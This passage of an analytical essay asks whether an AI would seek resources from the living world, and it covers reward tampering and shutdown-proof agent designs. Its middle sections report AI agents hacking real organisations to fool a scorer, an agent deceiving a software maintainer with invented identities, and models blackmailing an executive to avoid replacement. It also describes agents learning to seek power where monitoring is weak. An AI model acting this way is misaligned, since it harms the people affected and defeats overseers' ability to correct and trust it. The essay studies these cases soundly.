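An agent that controls its own reward seems more likely to stay inside, since it can't get more than the maximum, but it can still lose the reward it has. In the second part of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. In their simplest case, the environment can replace the agent with a program that always sets the box to output 0. An agent that knows its environment and wants reward then behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve its own code, because it can give itself full reward while its code is intact and gets none once it is replaced.

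They expect something similar from an agent with a specific goal. It might look for a safe place to use the box by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. These options would affect living things very differently. An AI hidden on a forgotten server might use a few hundred watts, whereas an AI that eliminated threats might eliminate people first. We can't tell which option it would choose just from knowing that it wants to be safe. More generally, Tarsney argues that often none of an agent's options clearly gives it more power than the others, so the claim that agents seek power predicts little. He thinks the claim is more likely to be predictive if agents could gain absolute or near-absolute power.

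Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent could come to want control of its reward even if its developers had a perfect measure of what they wanted. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen describes the set-up as a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience what its reward depends on.

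Two explanations fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward could depend on the state of the world or only on the number that reaches the computer. The agent could test them by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward will go up while the world stays the same, which would show that the second explanation is correct. This happens because the computer receives only what the camera sends. Cohen and colleagues say that no observation can refute the idea that the sending of the reward itself satisfied the developers.

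An agent that only needs to keep a card in front of a camera would still have a reason to influence the biological world, because somebody might take the card away. It would also have a reason to guard against power cuts and broken cameras. More energy and equipment could always make the arrangement a little safer, but people need energy too. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his colleagues conclude that, on two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for things like growing food. In an article on The Decoder, they write that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

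How far the agent would go to protect its control depends heavily on how it values the future. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 at the end of each year that it is still in control, and has a 1% chance each year of losing control for good. If it counts all years equally, its expected total is 99. Halving the yearly risk raises this to 199, and halving it again raises it to 399, so better protection is always worthwhile. At a discount rate of 12% a year, the same rewards are worth about 7.6 today, and perfect safety would raise this only to about 8.3. An agent with that discount rate would install a backup generator but would gain little from taking over the power grid.

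Wanting safety also gives an agent less reason to seize energy if people could still defeat it. Taking their electricity would give them a strong reason to switch the agent off, so it might be safer using little and attracting no attention. The conclusion is most plausible for an agent that plans far ahead, is strong enough to ignore opposition and gives no weight to the people who would go hungry.

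Designers may also be able to build agents that have no incentive to tamper with their reward. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a reply to Ring and Orseau by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, recommends defining an agent's utility on its model of the world instead of on its raw inputs. Such an agent would avoid the delusion box, because changing its inputs wouldn't improve the world. It would need an accurate model, but Hibbard thinks an agent without one would have simpler problems, just as he might shoot himself if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose that an agent should judge possible futures by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by replacing that function with an easier one.

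If these designs work, they remove the main reason to think the agent would stay inside computers. An agent that can't achieve its goal by changing a number has to change whatever the number was supposed to measure. That may well be something physical, such as a factory's output or a river's health.

### Goals with an end

A limited goal gives an agent less reason to spread than a desire for endless reward does, but some limits work better than others. Even a small task gives an agent some reason to survive until it is done. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". This is true, but it gives the agent reason to take only modest precautions. A robot fetching coffee has a reason to keep its battery charged, but hardly any reason to secure the national grid.

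The pi-calculating AI shows how much depends on the details.

| What the AI wants | Reason to want more from outside |
|---|---|
| A billion digits, with the greatest possible certainty that they are right | It can always use more computers to check them |
| A billion digits, at 99% certainty | None once it reaches 99% |
| As many digits as possible before midnight | It wants more power today and has no use for it tomorrow |
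| As many digits as possible from the chips and power it now has | None, except to keep them running |

The goal in the first row has a definite end but can still lead to a very large demand for resources, for the same reason that Minsky's machine keeps building computers for a single proof. Simon's satisficing agent avoids this by stopping once the result is good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are not sure that such an agent would be safe, because nothing makes it choose a modest plan. To make sure of getting a billion digits, it could build a second, powerful AI that pursues the goal without restraint, as long as that plan passes its threshold.

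In the last row, the AI still has a reason to stop anyone from turning off its chips. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024) proposes removing that reason by training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would prefer calculating more digits in an hour to calculating fewer, but it would have no preference between a one-hour run and a two-hour run. With some further conditions, it would never resist shutdown. The agent would train on groups of short episodes that look the same to it, and it would get a smaller reward for choosing a run length it had already chosen in that group.

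Limiting the agent to an hour doesn't limit how many resources it takes in that hour. An agent that wanted as many digits as possible could still prefer a plan that used a neighbouring town's electricity. To stay inside computers, it would also have to treat the machines and power it was given as fixed, or give enough weight to others who use such resources.

### What training would produce

Developers who wanted an AI with such limits would need a way to build them in. On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains why they can't simply type in a goal like "make the world better". A reinforcement learner has actions, observations and rewards, and nobody knows where to put that sentence in the program so that the agent acts on its meaning. The same would be true of "stay inside the data centre". Language models make this easier because they can interpret written instructions, but how far they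 follow them still depends on their training.

A system can also come to want something other than what developers reward in training. Thorstad distinguishes external optimization, or what training rewards, from internal optimization, or what the system learns to pursue. For example, developers might reward a model for producing humanlike text, while the model develops a complicated set of internal aims that helps it do so. This is equally a problem for the claims that a system trained on text would care about text and that an agent trained with rewards would want reward. The hosts of Hear This Idea mention similar arguments that reward may not be what advanced agents mainly pursue in practice.

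Training on human writing is a poor reason to expect an AI to have purely digital goals and no interest in living things. A language model's only information about silage comes from text, for example, but that text is about cattle, farmers and winter. If a model picks up aims from human writing, many of them will probably concern people, places and animals, since that is what people write about.

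Developers also have commercial reasons not to limit an AI to short-term goals. A company that wants an AI to run a two-year construction project will not be satisfied with one whose goals extend only a few seconds ahead. Cohen calls a learner myopic if it picks each action to get the largest possible next reward. Such an agent has no reason to build defences that would not help it until next year. Cohen and his co-authors discuss myopia, risk aversion and imitating humans as ways to avoid reward tampering, though they have concerns about all three. But he also describes reinforcement learning as the natural method for anyone who wants an AI to pursue a long-term goal without merely copying a person.

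Correcting an agent whenever it takes too many resources may not stop it from doing so. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* explains that gaining power often produces useful results that training rewards, so punishing power-seeking when someone notices it could teach an agent to seek power discreetly or where monitoring is weak. For example, an agent that borrowed idle servers to finish its work faster might learn to leave them alone only during inspections. Its developers would then think it was content with the machines it had.

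## What AI agents have sought so far

In 2026, AI companies and outside investigators published several accounts of AI agents that went beyond their instructions. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps and can use tools such as a web browser. Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, so investigators can often see what an agent was trying to get as well as what it did. This reasoning may be incomplete, but it is early evidence of which instrumental goals real systems adopt and whether those goals involve anything outside a computer.

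### A passing score

The largest of these incidents happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed account of the agents' motives is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts.

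OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. In an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs, the flaw gave no way to reach the flag. Agents with these impossible tasks looked for another way to pass. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 later took part in the attack.

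The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the flag in the wrong way. Hundreds of them attacked a company, and METR found that the attack grew out of their efforts to understand and fool this scorer. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

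Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR later had an AI model tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
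| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents acted mainly because of the scorer, and about 30 mainly because of solutions or records. METR didn't have time to check the tags carefully and thinks these two motives were often hard to tell apart, so Fortune's account may be roughly right.

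The third and fourth rows are the most relevant to instrumental convergence. Many agents had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them, but hoped that wider access would be useful. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems, and METR doesn't know what they used it for, if anything. This looks a lot like acquiring resources to keep options open. But about 95% of the agents involved were copies of the same model, and all or nearly all of them were trying to pass the same benchmark, so the incident shows little about whether agents with very different final goals would want the same things.

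Survival is also on Bostrom's list of convergent goals, but some of these agents gave it up quite readily. They ran experiments that were likely to end their own run or make them fail their task, so that other agents could learn from the result. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, but eventually agreed after others urged it to go ahead. It thought the scorer would fail it anyway, so its own utility might already be near zero. That explains why it had little to lose, but not why it would act for the benefit of other agents. An OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents' training to collaborate in certain cases could explain this, but METR did not investigate that possibility.

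The agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, but rarely about how to avoid human attention. METR found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to what was going on, but no agent did.

### Flags, money and records

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of these runs, versions of Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations while looking for a flag. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

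One of these runs contains an unusually clear chain of instrumental goals. A model called Mythos 5 needed an online account to carry out its plan, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. When it couldn't find a free phone number, it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one. None of them worked, but it then found a free email provider that would accept it and continued with its plan. Omohundro's chess robot robs banks for much the same reason, but Mythos 5 tried to get only a small amount for one purchase and had no use for the money after finding a free alternative.

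The same run had a side effect that Mythos 5 had not planned. Fifteen real systems, including one belonging to a security company, ran the harmful software the model had published. Mythos 5 hadn't known the company existed, but it used the credentials it received to go further into the company's systems.

The models also responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Under the rule $G > C + W$, the research model seems to have given some weight to real victims, but that weight affected its actions only once it believed the victims were real.

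Anthropic says it saw no evidence in these runs of a model "pursuing a goal of its own". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes its models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". These descriptions are compatible because an agent can get its goal from the task it was given, such as getting a flag, and still disregard limits that the people who set the task took for granted.

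Over the next few months, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. On 15 October, India's computer emergency agency announced that AI agents doing research and evaluation work had reached business records and personal data in Indian organisations. None of the organisations had noticed, according to The Indian Express's *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* mentions an OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian national healthcare database while conducting research. The database concerns human bodies, but nothing in the report suggests that the agent sought anything from it except information.

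### Acting on people

*Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a case in which an agent put pressure on a person. In July 2026, AISI ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access and switching off some safety filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

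Most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent to get harmful code into a real open-source project, as a way to help it solve the challenge. The project's maintainers had to approve the code, so the agent researched them, invented several online identities and used these to press one maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The agent also messaged other people to persuade them to run its code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

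This is deliberate influence on the biological world, on a very small scale. The agent needed someone's approval and tried to change what that person did. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that the challenge was impossible by permitted means, but AISI also saw this behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. AISI isn't sure when the agent understood that the people were real.

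The Hugging Face agents turned down a similar opportunity. One of them found it could email a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. It asked the other agents to consent, and one vetoed the plan because it would be unwanted contact or social engineering (manipulating people to get access). The first agent dropped the idea. METR points out that these agents were already using a hacked system. They seem to have given some weight to leaving an individual alone, but much less to leaving a company's servers alone. METR found other small concessions like this, but says ethical concerns only rarely limited what the agents did.

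Anthropic disclosed a different sort of case in October, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form claiming that it might have information about a killing. The model's instructions prohibited purchases, logins and anything destructive, but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The tip went to spam and never reached the detectives.

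The model had nothing to gain from misleading the police. Its task required some action on the page, and filling in the form was the obvious one. If a detective had followed up the tip, the wasted hours and the distress to the victim's family would have been side effects of an unrelated task.

### A simulated person in danger

Before these incidents, Anthropic had tested whether models would harm a person who stood in the way of their goals. Its study, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), had each of 16 models from several developers manage email at a fictional company and pursue a harmless business goal. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and that he was having an affair. The model could do nothing, object, or use the affair against him.

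Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs with the same prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic says that models from every major provider it tested showed some willingness to behave harmfully, and that this came from "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion (reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026).

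A more extreme version put the executive's life at risk. He was alone in a server room with too little oxygen and a dangerous temperature, and an automatic alert was about to call the emergency services. The model could cancel the alert, which would probably kill him and so prevent the model's replacement. Most of the models were willing to do so in this set-up. The model only had to cancel a message, but the result depended on how long a human body can survive those conditions. An AI can therefore affect living things without a robot if people rely on the computers it controls.

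Anthropic acknowledged that the scenarios were highly contrived. It had deliberately closed off milder ways for the model to protect its goal. It also put the important facts close together, so a model might have taken the executive's affair as a hint about what it was supposed to do. The models' own remarks suggest that realism mattered a good deal. In one version of the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said it believed the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. This comparison doesn't show that the belief caused the behaviour, because the runs were grouped by what the model said.

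O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* reports that other researchers have reproduced, in Claude and other models, the blackmail of a user who planned to turn the model off, but that no case is known outside research. It says people usually attribute such behaviour to subtle conflicts in the model's instructions. According to a brief news summary, *Anthropic resolves Claude model glitches after removing evil AI stories*, newer Claude models have not blackmailed anyone since Anthropic removed fiction about evil AI from their training data. If that is right, the blackmail came partly from those stories, and not only from the models' reasoning that it would serve their goals. That would support Heylighen's view that a language model's behaviour depends heavily on the human writing it was trained on.

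However, the fix seems to have been fairly narrow. Mythos 5, the model that put pressure on the software maintainer, is a newer Claude model. It had a hard task and was dealing with a real person whose approval would help. No one had planted a secret for it to find, and it faced no threat of replacement.

### Digital interests or digital tools

AI agents have so far sought flags, scores, passwords and records. The one that looked for money wanted it to pay for a phone number. None of them tried to obtain land, fuel or water, and they contacted people mostly to get software accepted or a form filled in. Someone who expects an AI to stay inside its data centre could take this as reassuring evidence that agents are interested only in digital things.

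But these agents had only digital tools, and most of them were taking computer security tests that lasted a few days at most. An agent searching for a hidden flag over a web connection has no reason to affect living things. Suppose one kind of agent would never harm living things, and another kind would do so whenever it helped. If the first kind had a 100% chance of doing no such harm in these tests and the second kind a 99% chance, then seeing no harm would shift the odds toward the first kind by a factor of only 1.01. So the fact that these agents showed no physical ambitions is almost no evidence about what agents with physical tools would do.

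How the agents treated people is better evidence, because people were within their reach. Mythos 5 treated a maintainer as a means to a digital goal, while an agent in the Hugging Face attack decided that emailing a researcher would be wrong. So an agent with a digital goal can still act on things that aren't digital, and agents don't always treat people only as obstacles or tools. The incidents don't support much more than that, because agents took no unsanctioned action in 112 of AISI's 122 runs, and AISI had set up the tests in ways that made such behaviour more likely.

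The restriction to digital tools is also becoming less realistic. At Anthropic's offices, a Claude-based agent called Claudius runs vending machines. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* describes how it finds suppliers and orders snacks, which a human puts in the fridge. Claudius influences the physical world through people, though so far employees have out-negotiated it, talking it into so many bad deals that it lost money. Anthropic has also announced a preview of a standard for AI agents that operate physical devices, starting with research laboratories and manufacturers.

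### A more informative test

METR did not investigate whether the Hugging Face agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry into such an incident should answer this question, among others. To answer it for living things, a test would give an agent a goal unrelated to them, the means to affect them, and some reason to do so. The test would also need a comparison case with nothing alive in it, because an agent that drains a pond might drain a lifeless reservoir just as readily.

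For example, an agent could run the cooling system of a small data centre, with the goal of completing as much computation as possible. It can buy water from a supplier or drain a pond on the site for free. In half the runs the pond contains fish, and in the other half it contains only water. The experimenters vary how much computing time the agent saves by draining the pond. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

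| Computing time saved | Drains the pond without fish | Drains the pond with fish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 90% | 5% |
| 10 minutes | 98% | 20% |
| 100 minutes | 100% | 60% |
| 1,000 minutes | 100% | 95% |

An indifferent agent would produce the same percentages in both columns. This agent gives the fish some weight. It drains their pond half the time at some point between 10 and 100 minutes, and that point roughly measures $W$ in units of the agent's own goal. Repeating the test with and without an instruction to protect wildlife would help distinguish concern for the fish from obedience.

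The agent should have several ordinary ways to solve its problem, and the fish should be one detail among many, so that the test doesn't appear to be about them. The test should also run for weeks and let the agent acquire more water and power than it needs, so that experimenters can see whether it stops when it has enough.

The hardest problem is that the agent may not believe the pond is real. Models in both the 2025 study and the 2026 incidents considered whether their surroundings were real, and were sometimes wrong. Using a tank of real algae might help, since the experimenters would lose very little if the agent drained it. However, an agent willing to drain a tank of algae might still hesitate to drain a pond of fish, so the test would have to move gradually towards animals that people have stronger reasons to protect.

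## What energy and matter the living world holds

The experimenters in the pond test would decide how much the agent gains by draining the pond. Outside a test, the gain depends on how much energy and material living things hold, and on what the agent could use instead. Scientists have estimated most of these amounts for other purposes, so we can check whether a forest or a human body would be worth much to an AI as a resource.

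In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares writes that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight over the same area. He adds that he is quoting from memory and hasn't done the calculation for years.

### Sunlight, plants and data centres

The Sun gives off about $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ watts. *Life's Energy and Information* puts the power of the Soviet Union's largest hydrogen bomb at about a twentieth of that, for roughly a hundred-millionth of a second. Earth intercepts only about $1.75 \times 10^{17}$ watts of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion, according to Freitas (1999) in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*.

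About half of that sunlight warms the ground and the sea. Kleidon (2012), in *How does the Earth system generate and maintain thermodynamic disequilibrium*, uses an average of 170 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface for this. He estimates that photosynthesis turns sunlight into chemical energy at a rate of 215 terawatts (trillion watts) and that organisms use about half of this to stay alive, which leaves roughly 100 terawatts.

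Computing infrastructure uses far less. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data centres' electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts. It projects 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, close to one doubling in five years. The last column below shows how many such doublings data centres would need to match each of the other flows.

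| Flow of energy | Terawatts | Doublings from data centres' 2025 level |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in 2025 | 0.055 | 0 |
| All human energy use, about 2012 | 17 | 8 |
| Photosynthesis, less what organisms use themselves | about 100 | 11 |
| Sunlight that the Earth's surface absorbs | 87,000 | 21 |
| Sunlight that the Earth intercepts | 175,000 | 22 |
| The Sun's whole output | $3.8 \times 10^{14}$ | 53 |

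The amount of energy in the living world matters for an AI that keeps growing, like the pi-calculating AI. An AI that only wanted to keep today's data centres running would not need that energy.

### The energy in a square metre

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that all living things together contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. *Human domination of the biosphere* (Schramski, Gattie and Brown, 2015) converts carbon to energy at 35 billion joules per tonne. At that rate, all living things hold about 19 zettajoules ($19 \times 10^{21}$ joules).

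The conversion factor of 35 billion joules per tonne of carbon looks about right. *Unveiling patterns in human dominated landscapes* counts dry plant matter as twice the mass of its carbon, which makes the factor equal to 17.5 million joules per kilogram of dry matter. *Practical and thermodynamic constraints on electromicrobially accelerated CO2 mineralization* equates 300 exajoules with about 20 billion tonnes of dry biomass, or 15 million joules per kilogram. The lower figure would reduce the results below by about a seventh.

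Soares's claim is about a square metre, and nearly all the accessible biomass is on land. Bar-On and colleagues put 470 billion tonnes of the carbon there. Land covers 29% of the Earth's surface, or about $1.48 \times 10^{14}$ square metres, so an average square metre holds

$$\frac{470 \times 10^{9}\ \text{t} \times 35 \times 10^{9}\ \text{J/t}}{1.48 \times 10^{14}\ \text{m}^2} \approx 111\ \text{million joules}$$

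At 170 watts, a day's sunlight brings 14.7 million joules to the same square metre. Burning everything on it would therefore release as much energy as about 7.6 days of sunlight, so Soares remembered the figure accurately. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas (2000) uses rounder numbers and gets a factor of ten, comparing 100 million joules of biomass with at most 10 million joules of visible sunlight in an eight-hour day.

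Biomass per square metre varies widely around this average. Forests store close to 80% of all biomass, according to *The Woody Planet*. If they hold 80% of the biomass on land and cover about a third of the land, a square metre of forest stores energy equal to about 18 days of sunlight, compared with a little over two days for other land. The sea's six billion tonnes of living carbon store only about an hour's sunlight per square metre, spread through water that is often kilometres deep.

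Living things hold little energy compared with sunlight or nuclear fuel. Together they store about as much as the Earth's surface absorbs from sunlight in two and a half days, or as the Sun gives off in 50 millionths of a second. Schramski and colleagues estimate that recoverable fossil fuels hold up to 40 zettajoules, about twice the energy in all living things, and that recoverable nuclear fuel holds about 500 zettajoules.

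The stock is enormous, however, compared with what data centres use now. If power stations turned a third of its energy into electricity, it would run data centres at their 2025 rate of consumption for about 3,700 years. If their consumption doubled every five years, it would last about 45 years.

Human bodies would supply very little fuel. Humanity contains about 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning it would release about as much energy as the Earth's surface absorbs from sunlight in 24 seconds. Burned in power stations, it would run the data centres of 2025 for less than five months, even ignoring the energy needed to dry the bodies. An indifferent AI that wanted energy would have a much stronger reason to burn wood than to burn people.

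### The atoms

Yudkowsky's line was about atoms, so energy may be the wrong thing to measure. Freitas compares the composition of the human body with that of the Earth's crust, treating the body as representative of living things.

| Element | Share of the human body by weight | Share of the Earth's crust by weight |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 61% | 47% |
| Carbon | 23% | 0.03% |
| Hydrogen | 10% | 0.14% |
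| Silicon | 0.03% | 28% |
| Aluminium | 0.00001% | 8% |

Living things would be a very poor source of material for an AI that builds silicon chips and aluminium frames. Ordinary rock is about a thousand times richer in silicon than a person is. Oxygen and hydrogen are available from seawater. Carbon is the exception, since it is about 700 times more concentrated in a human body than in the Earth's crust.

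Freitas imagined microscopic robots that copy themselves by consuming living things. They would need carbon because they would be made mostly of diamond-like material. Biomass would have the unusual advantage of supplying both building material and power, whereas ordinary rock contains almost no usable energy. He calls the robots' consumption of the world's ecosystems "global ecophagy". He thinks such robots would be hard to build and are highly unlikely to arise by accident.

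Even these robots would run into shortages. Freitas's designs are 4 to 8% sulphur, while the body is only 0.2%, so waiting for enough sulphur could make copying take up to 41 times as long. Diamond also stores more energy per unit of volume than wood or protein, so the robots might not be able to turn all the biosphere's carbon into copies of themselves using only the biosphere's chemical energy.

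An AI with ordinary factories could get carbon from much larger sources than living things. By Freitas's figures, living things hold 550 billion tonnes of carbon, while the sea holds about 38,000 billion tonnes in dissolved form and carbonate rocks hold about 10 million billion tonnes. Extracting carbon from the sea or rocks takes energy, but this matters less for an AI with abundant power. The case for using living things as material therefore depends on a speculative technology and on energy being scarce.

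### The place where life grows

A tree is worth less to an AI that has a use for the ground under it than to a forester who fells it. Freitas gives average plant growth on land as 0.426 kilograms of carbon per square metre per year. At 35 million joules per kilogram, a year's growth on a square metre stores about 15 million joules, roughly the energy of one day's sunlight on that area and far less than a solar panel there would capture in a year.

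The table below compares three ways of getting electricity from an average square metre of land. The assumptions are that power stations turn a third of the energy in plants into electricity, that solar panels turn 20% of sunlight into electricity, and that panels cover a third of a solar farm. The table leaves out the energy used to harvest plants or make panels.

| Use of the land | Electricity in one year (million joules) | Electricity in ten years (million joules) |
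|---|---|---|
| Burn everything on it once | 37 | 37 |
| Burn each year's growth | 5 | 50 |
| Build a solar farm | 360 | 3,600 |

A solar farm would take about 38 days to produce as much energy as burning the trees on the same site. An AI that had already decided to clear the site could also burn the trees, but over ten years they would add only about 1% to the site's energy output. For most AI systems, then, the valuable resource is the land and the sunlight that falls on it.

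Soares replies that energy now can be worth more than energy later. He suggests that burning the biosphere could speed up an AI's thinking or its space probes, and that an earlier start would let it reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range. The benefit depends on how fast the AI is growing. If its resources double every year, a joule today is worth two joules next year. At that rate, a solar farm that never wears out is worth about 520 million joules per square metre today, compared with 37 million for burning the biosphere. The two are equal only if the AI's resources double about every 26 days.

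So the stock of living matter could be valuable during extremely fast growth, but otherwise it adds little. In his reply to Soares, Christiano grants that an AI could develop slightly faster by harvesting the biosphere, but calls the effect a rounding error compared with the gain from building industry as fast as possible. These numbers support his view if growth is slower than a monthly doubling.

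Human history also suggests that taking over land does more damage than collecting fuel. According to Schramski and colleagues, people have reduced the world's living biomass by about 45% in the last 2,000 years. The main cause was land-use change, such as clearing forest for farms. Most people who cleared forests had nothing against them and wanted land to grow food. People have transformed about 83% of the land that isn't under ice, and they take about 40% of plant growth on land and more than 56% of accessible fresh water.

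An AI could want to use the same places to generate power. In a passage that Freitas quotes, the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler imagines artificial plants, with leaves no more efficient than solar cells, "crowding the biosphere with an inedible foliage". Drexler was describing self-copying machines, but an ordinary solar farm also takes light that plants would otherwise use.

### How much land an AI would want

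The amount of land needed is small at present. Under the same assumptions as before, a solar farm produces about 11 watts per square metre on average. Running every data centre in the world on solar power in 2025 would have taken about 4,900 square kilometres, roughly twice the area of Luxembourg. Meeting the data-centre demand that the IEA projects for 2030 would take about 9,600 square kilometres. Supplying all the energy people use with solar power would take about 1% of the world's land.

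Data centres mostly take power from the grid, but some developers are building gas-fired plants on site because grid connections are slow. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States. Its satellite tracking shows that developers have begun clearing land or building at about a fifth of the American projects. The computers take up little room. By 2027, a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Most of the land goes to the power supply, and a gas plant needs less land than a solar farm but pollutes the air.

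Other industries may matter more than the data centres. The IEA estimates that economic growth caused by AI could raise the world's energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035. One per cent of the 17 terawatts in the first table is 170 gigawatts, three times what data centres used in 2025. Some of that demand would come from factories, mines and roads, which also need land. But higher demand doesn't always require more land, since a factory can often get more power from the same site by replacing old equipment.

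Solar farms on all the world's land would produce about 30,000 times the electricity that data centres used in 2025. If data centres' use kept growing, it would reach that level after 15 doublings. That would take until about 2100 at one doubling every five years, or 15 years at one doubling a year.

Deserts could hold the solar farms for a while. After ten doublings, the farms would cover 5 million square kilometres, a little over 3% of the land, and could still fit inside the Sahara. But once they filled the emptiest third of the land, fewer than two more doublings would fill the rest. An AI that grew only tenfold would therefore have almost no reason to clear a forest for power. If it grew a hundred thousandfold on Earth, it would have to take forests, move out to sea or find another source of energy.

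### Supplies beyond the Earth

An AI could also get energy and matter from space. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued for years that advanced AI systems will mostly leave Earth, because space suits robots much better than it suits people and has far more resources than the thin layer of life on Earth. The Sun's output supports his claim about resources, since it is 2.2 billion times the energy that Earth intercepts.

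Even near Earth, a solar panel in constant sunlight above the atmosphere receives about 1,370 watts per square metre, eight times the average at the Earth's surface. Companies have started planning to use this sunlight for computing. Google announced in November 2025 that it planned to launch two prototype satellites carrying AI chips by early 2027, and SpaceX applied in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres.

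In *The Moon Should Be a Computer*, the AI engineer Omar Shams (2025) favors building computers on the Moon over building them on Earth or in low orbit. He argues that waste heat will eventually limit computing on Earth, and that too many satellites in low orbit could set off a chain of collisions. The Moon has silicon in its soil and nothing living on it. He proposes sending robots that can build more robots, mine the surface and set up chip factories. With chips and solar panels on half its surface, he says, the Moon could do a billion times as much computing as Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis that draws 150 megawatts.

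A billion clusters seems too high for today's chips. Solar panels of 20% efficiency covering half the Moon would power about nine million such clusters, so powering a billion would require chips roughly a hundred times more efficient. Still, an AI could get about 1,300 terawatts from those panels on the lifeless Moon, not far below the 1,700 it could get by covering all of Earth's land, including forests and fields, with solar farms.

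The main difficulty with computing in orbit is the cost of launch. Shams reports that SpaceX's Falcon 9 cut the price of reaching low orbit from about $50,000 a kilogram to about $3,000. Suppose each kilowatt of orbital computing, with its panels, radiators and chips, weighs 20 kilograms and lasts five years. Launch alone would then add $1.37 to the cost of each kilowatt-hour, many times what electricity usually costs on the ground. At $200 a kilogram, it would add about nine cents. So an AI that pays for launches has a reason to stay on Earth now, but could lose that reason if prices fell another fifteenfold.

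### Cold places and long waits

Some writers think the best places for computing are much further away. Milan Ćirković, who co-edited the volume with Yudkowsky's chapter, and Robert Bradbury argued in 2006 that advanced civilizations would move towards the cold outer parts of the galaxy. Their argument relies on a result in physics known as Landauer's limit, which is the least energy a computer must spend to erase one bit of information:

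$$E = k\,T \ln 2$$

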